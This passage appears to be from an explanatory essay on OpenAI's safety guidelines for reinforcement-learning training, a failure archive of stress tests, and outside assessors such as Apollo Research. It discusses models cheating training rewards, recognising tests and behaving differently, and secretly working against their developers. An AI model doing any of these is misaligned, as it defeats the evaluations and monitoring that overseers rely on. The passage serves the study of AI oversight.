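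Its guidelines combine several kinds of safeguard. Developers should clean up training tasks so they do not reward cheating, and measure the model's alignment, including with worst-case stress tests. They should contain and monitor the model, record dissenting views within the company, get approval from senior leaders and investigate incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should also track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so releasing the finished model requires another argument.

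A failure archive would fit among the stress tests. If it showed no failures but had missed some, containment and monitoring would still be in place to protect the outside world, provided that they don't have the same blind spots. The archive is better used this way than as the main evidence in a safety case, although thezvi doubts that even the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Two of his worries are that the guidelines list specific risks, which leaves out any that nobody thought of, and that they don't count an attempt as an incident when safeguards stopped it.

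The outside assessors that OpenAI has since brought in divide the question in a similar way. The company signed agreements with four of them on 16 November 2026, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, while complaining that their access falls short of what its chief executive had promised. Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine four claims:

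- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A clean archive is relevant only to the second claim. For an agent that recognises tests, the third is probably more informative, since employees give the agent real work and it has less reason to suspect an evaluation. But OpenAI has publicly disclosed that it monitors its internal use, and a model that learned this in training might mistake ordinary work for a test too.
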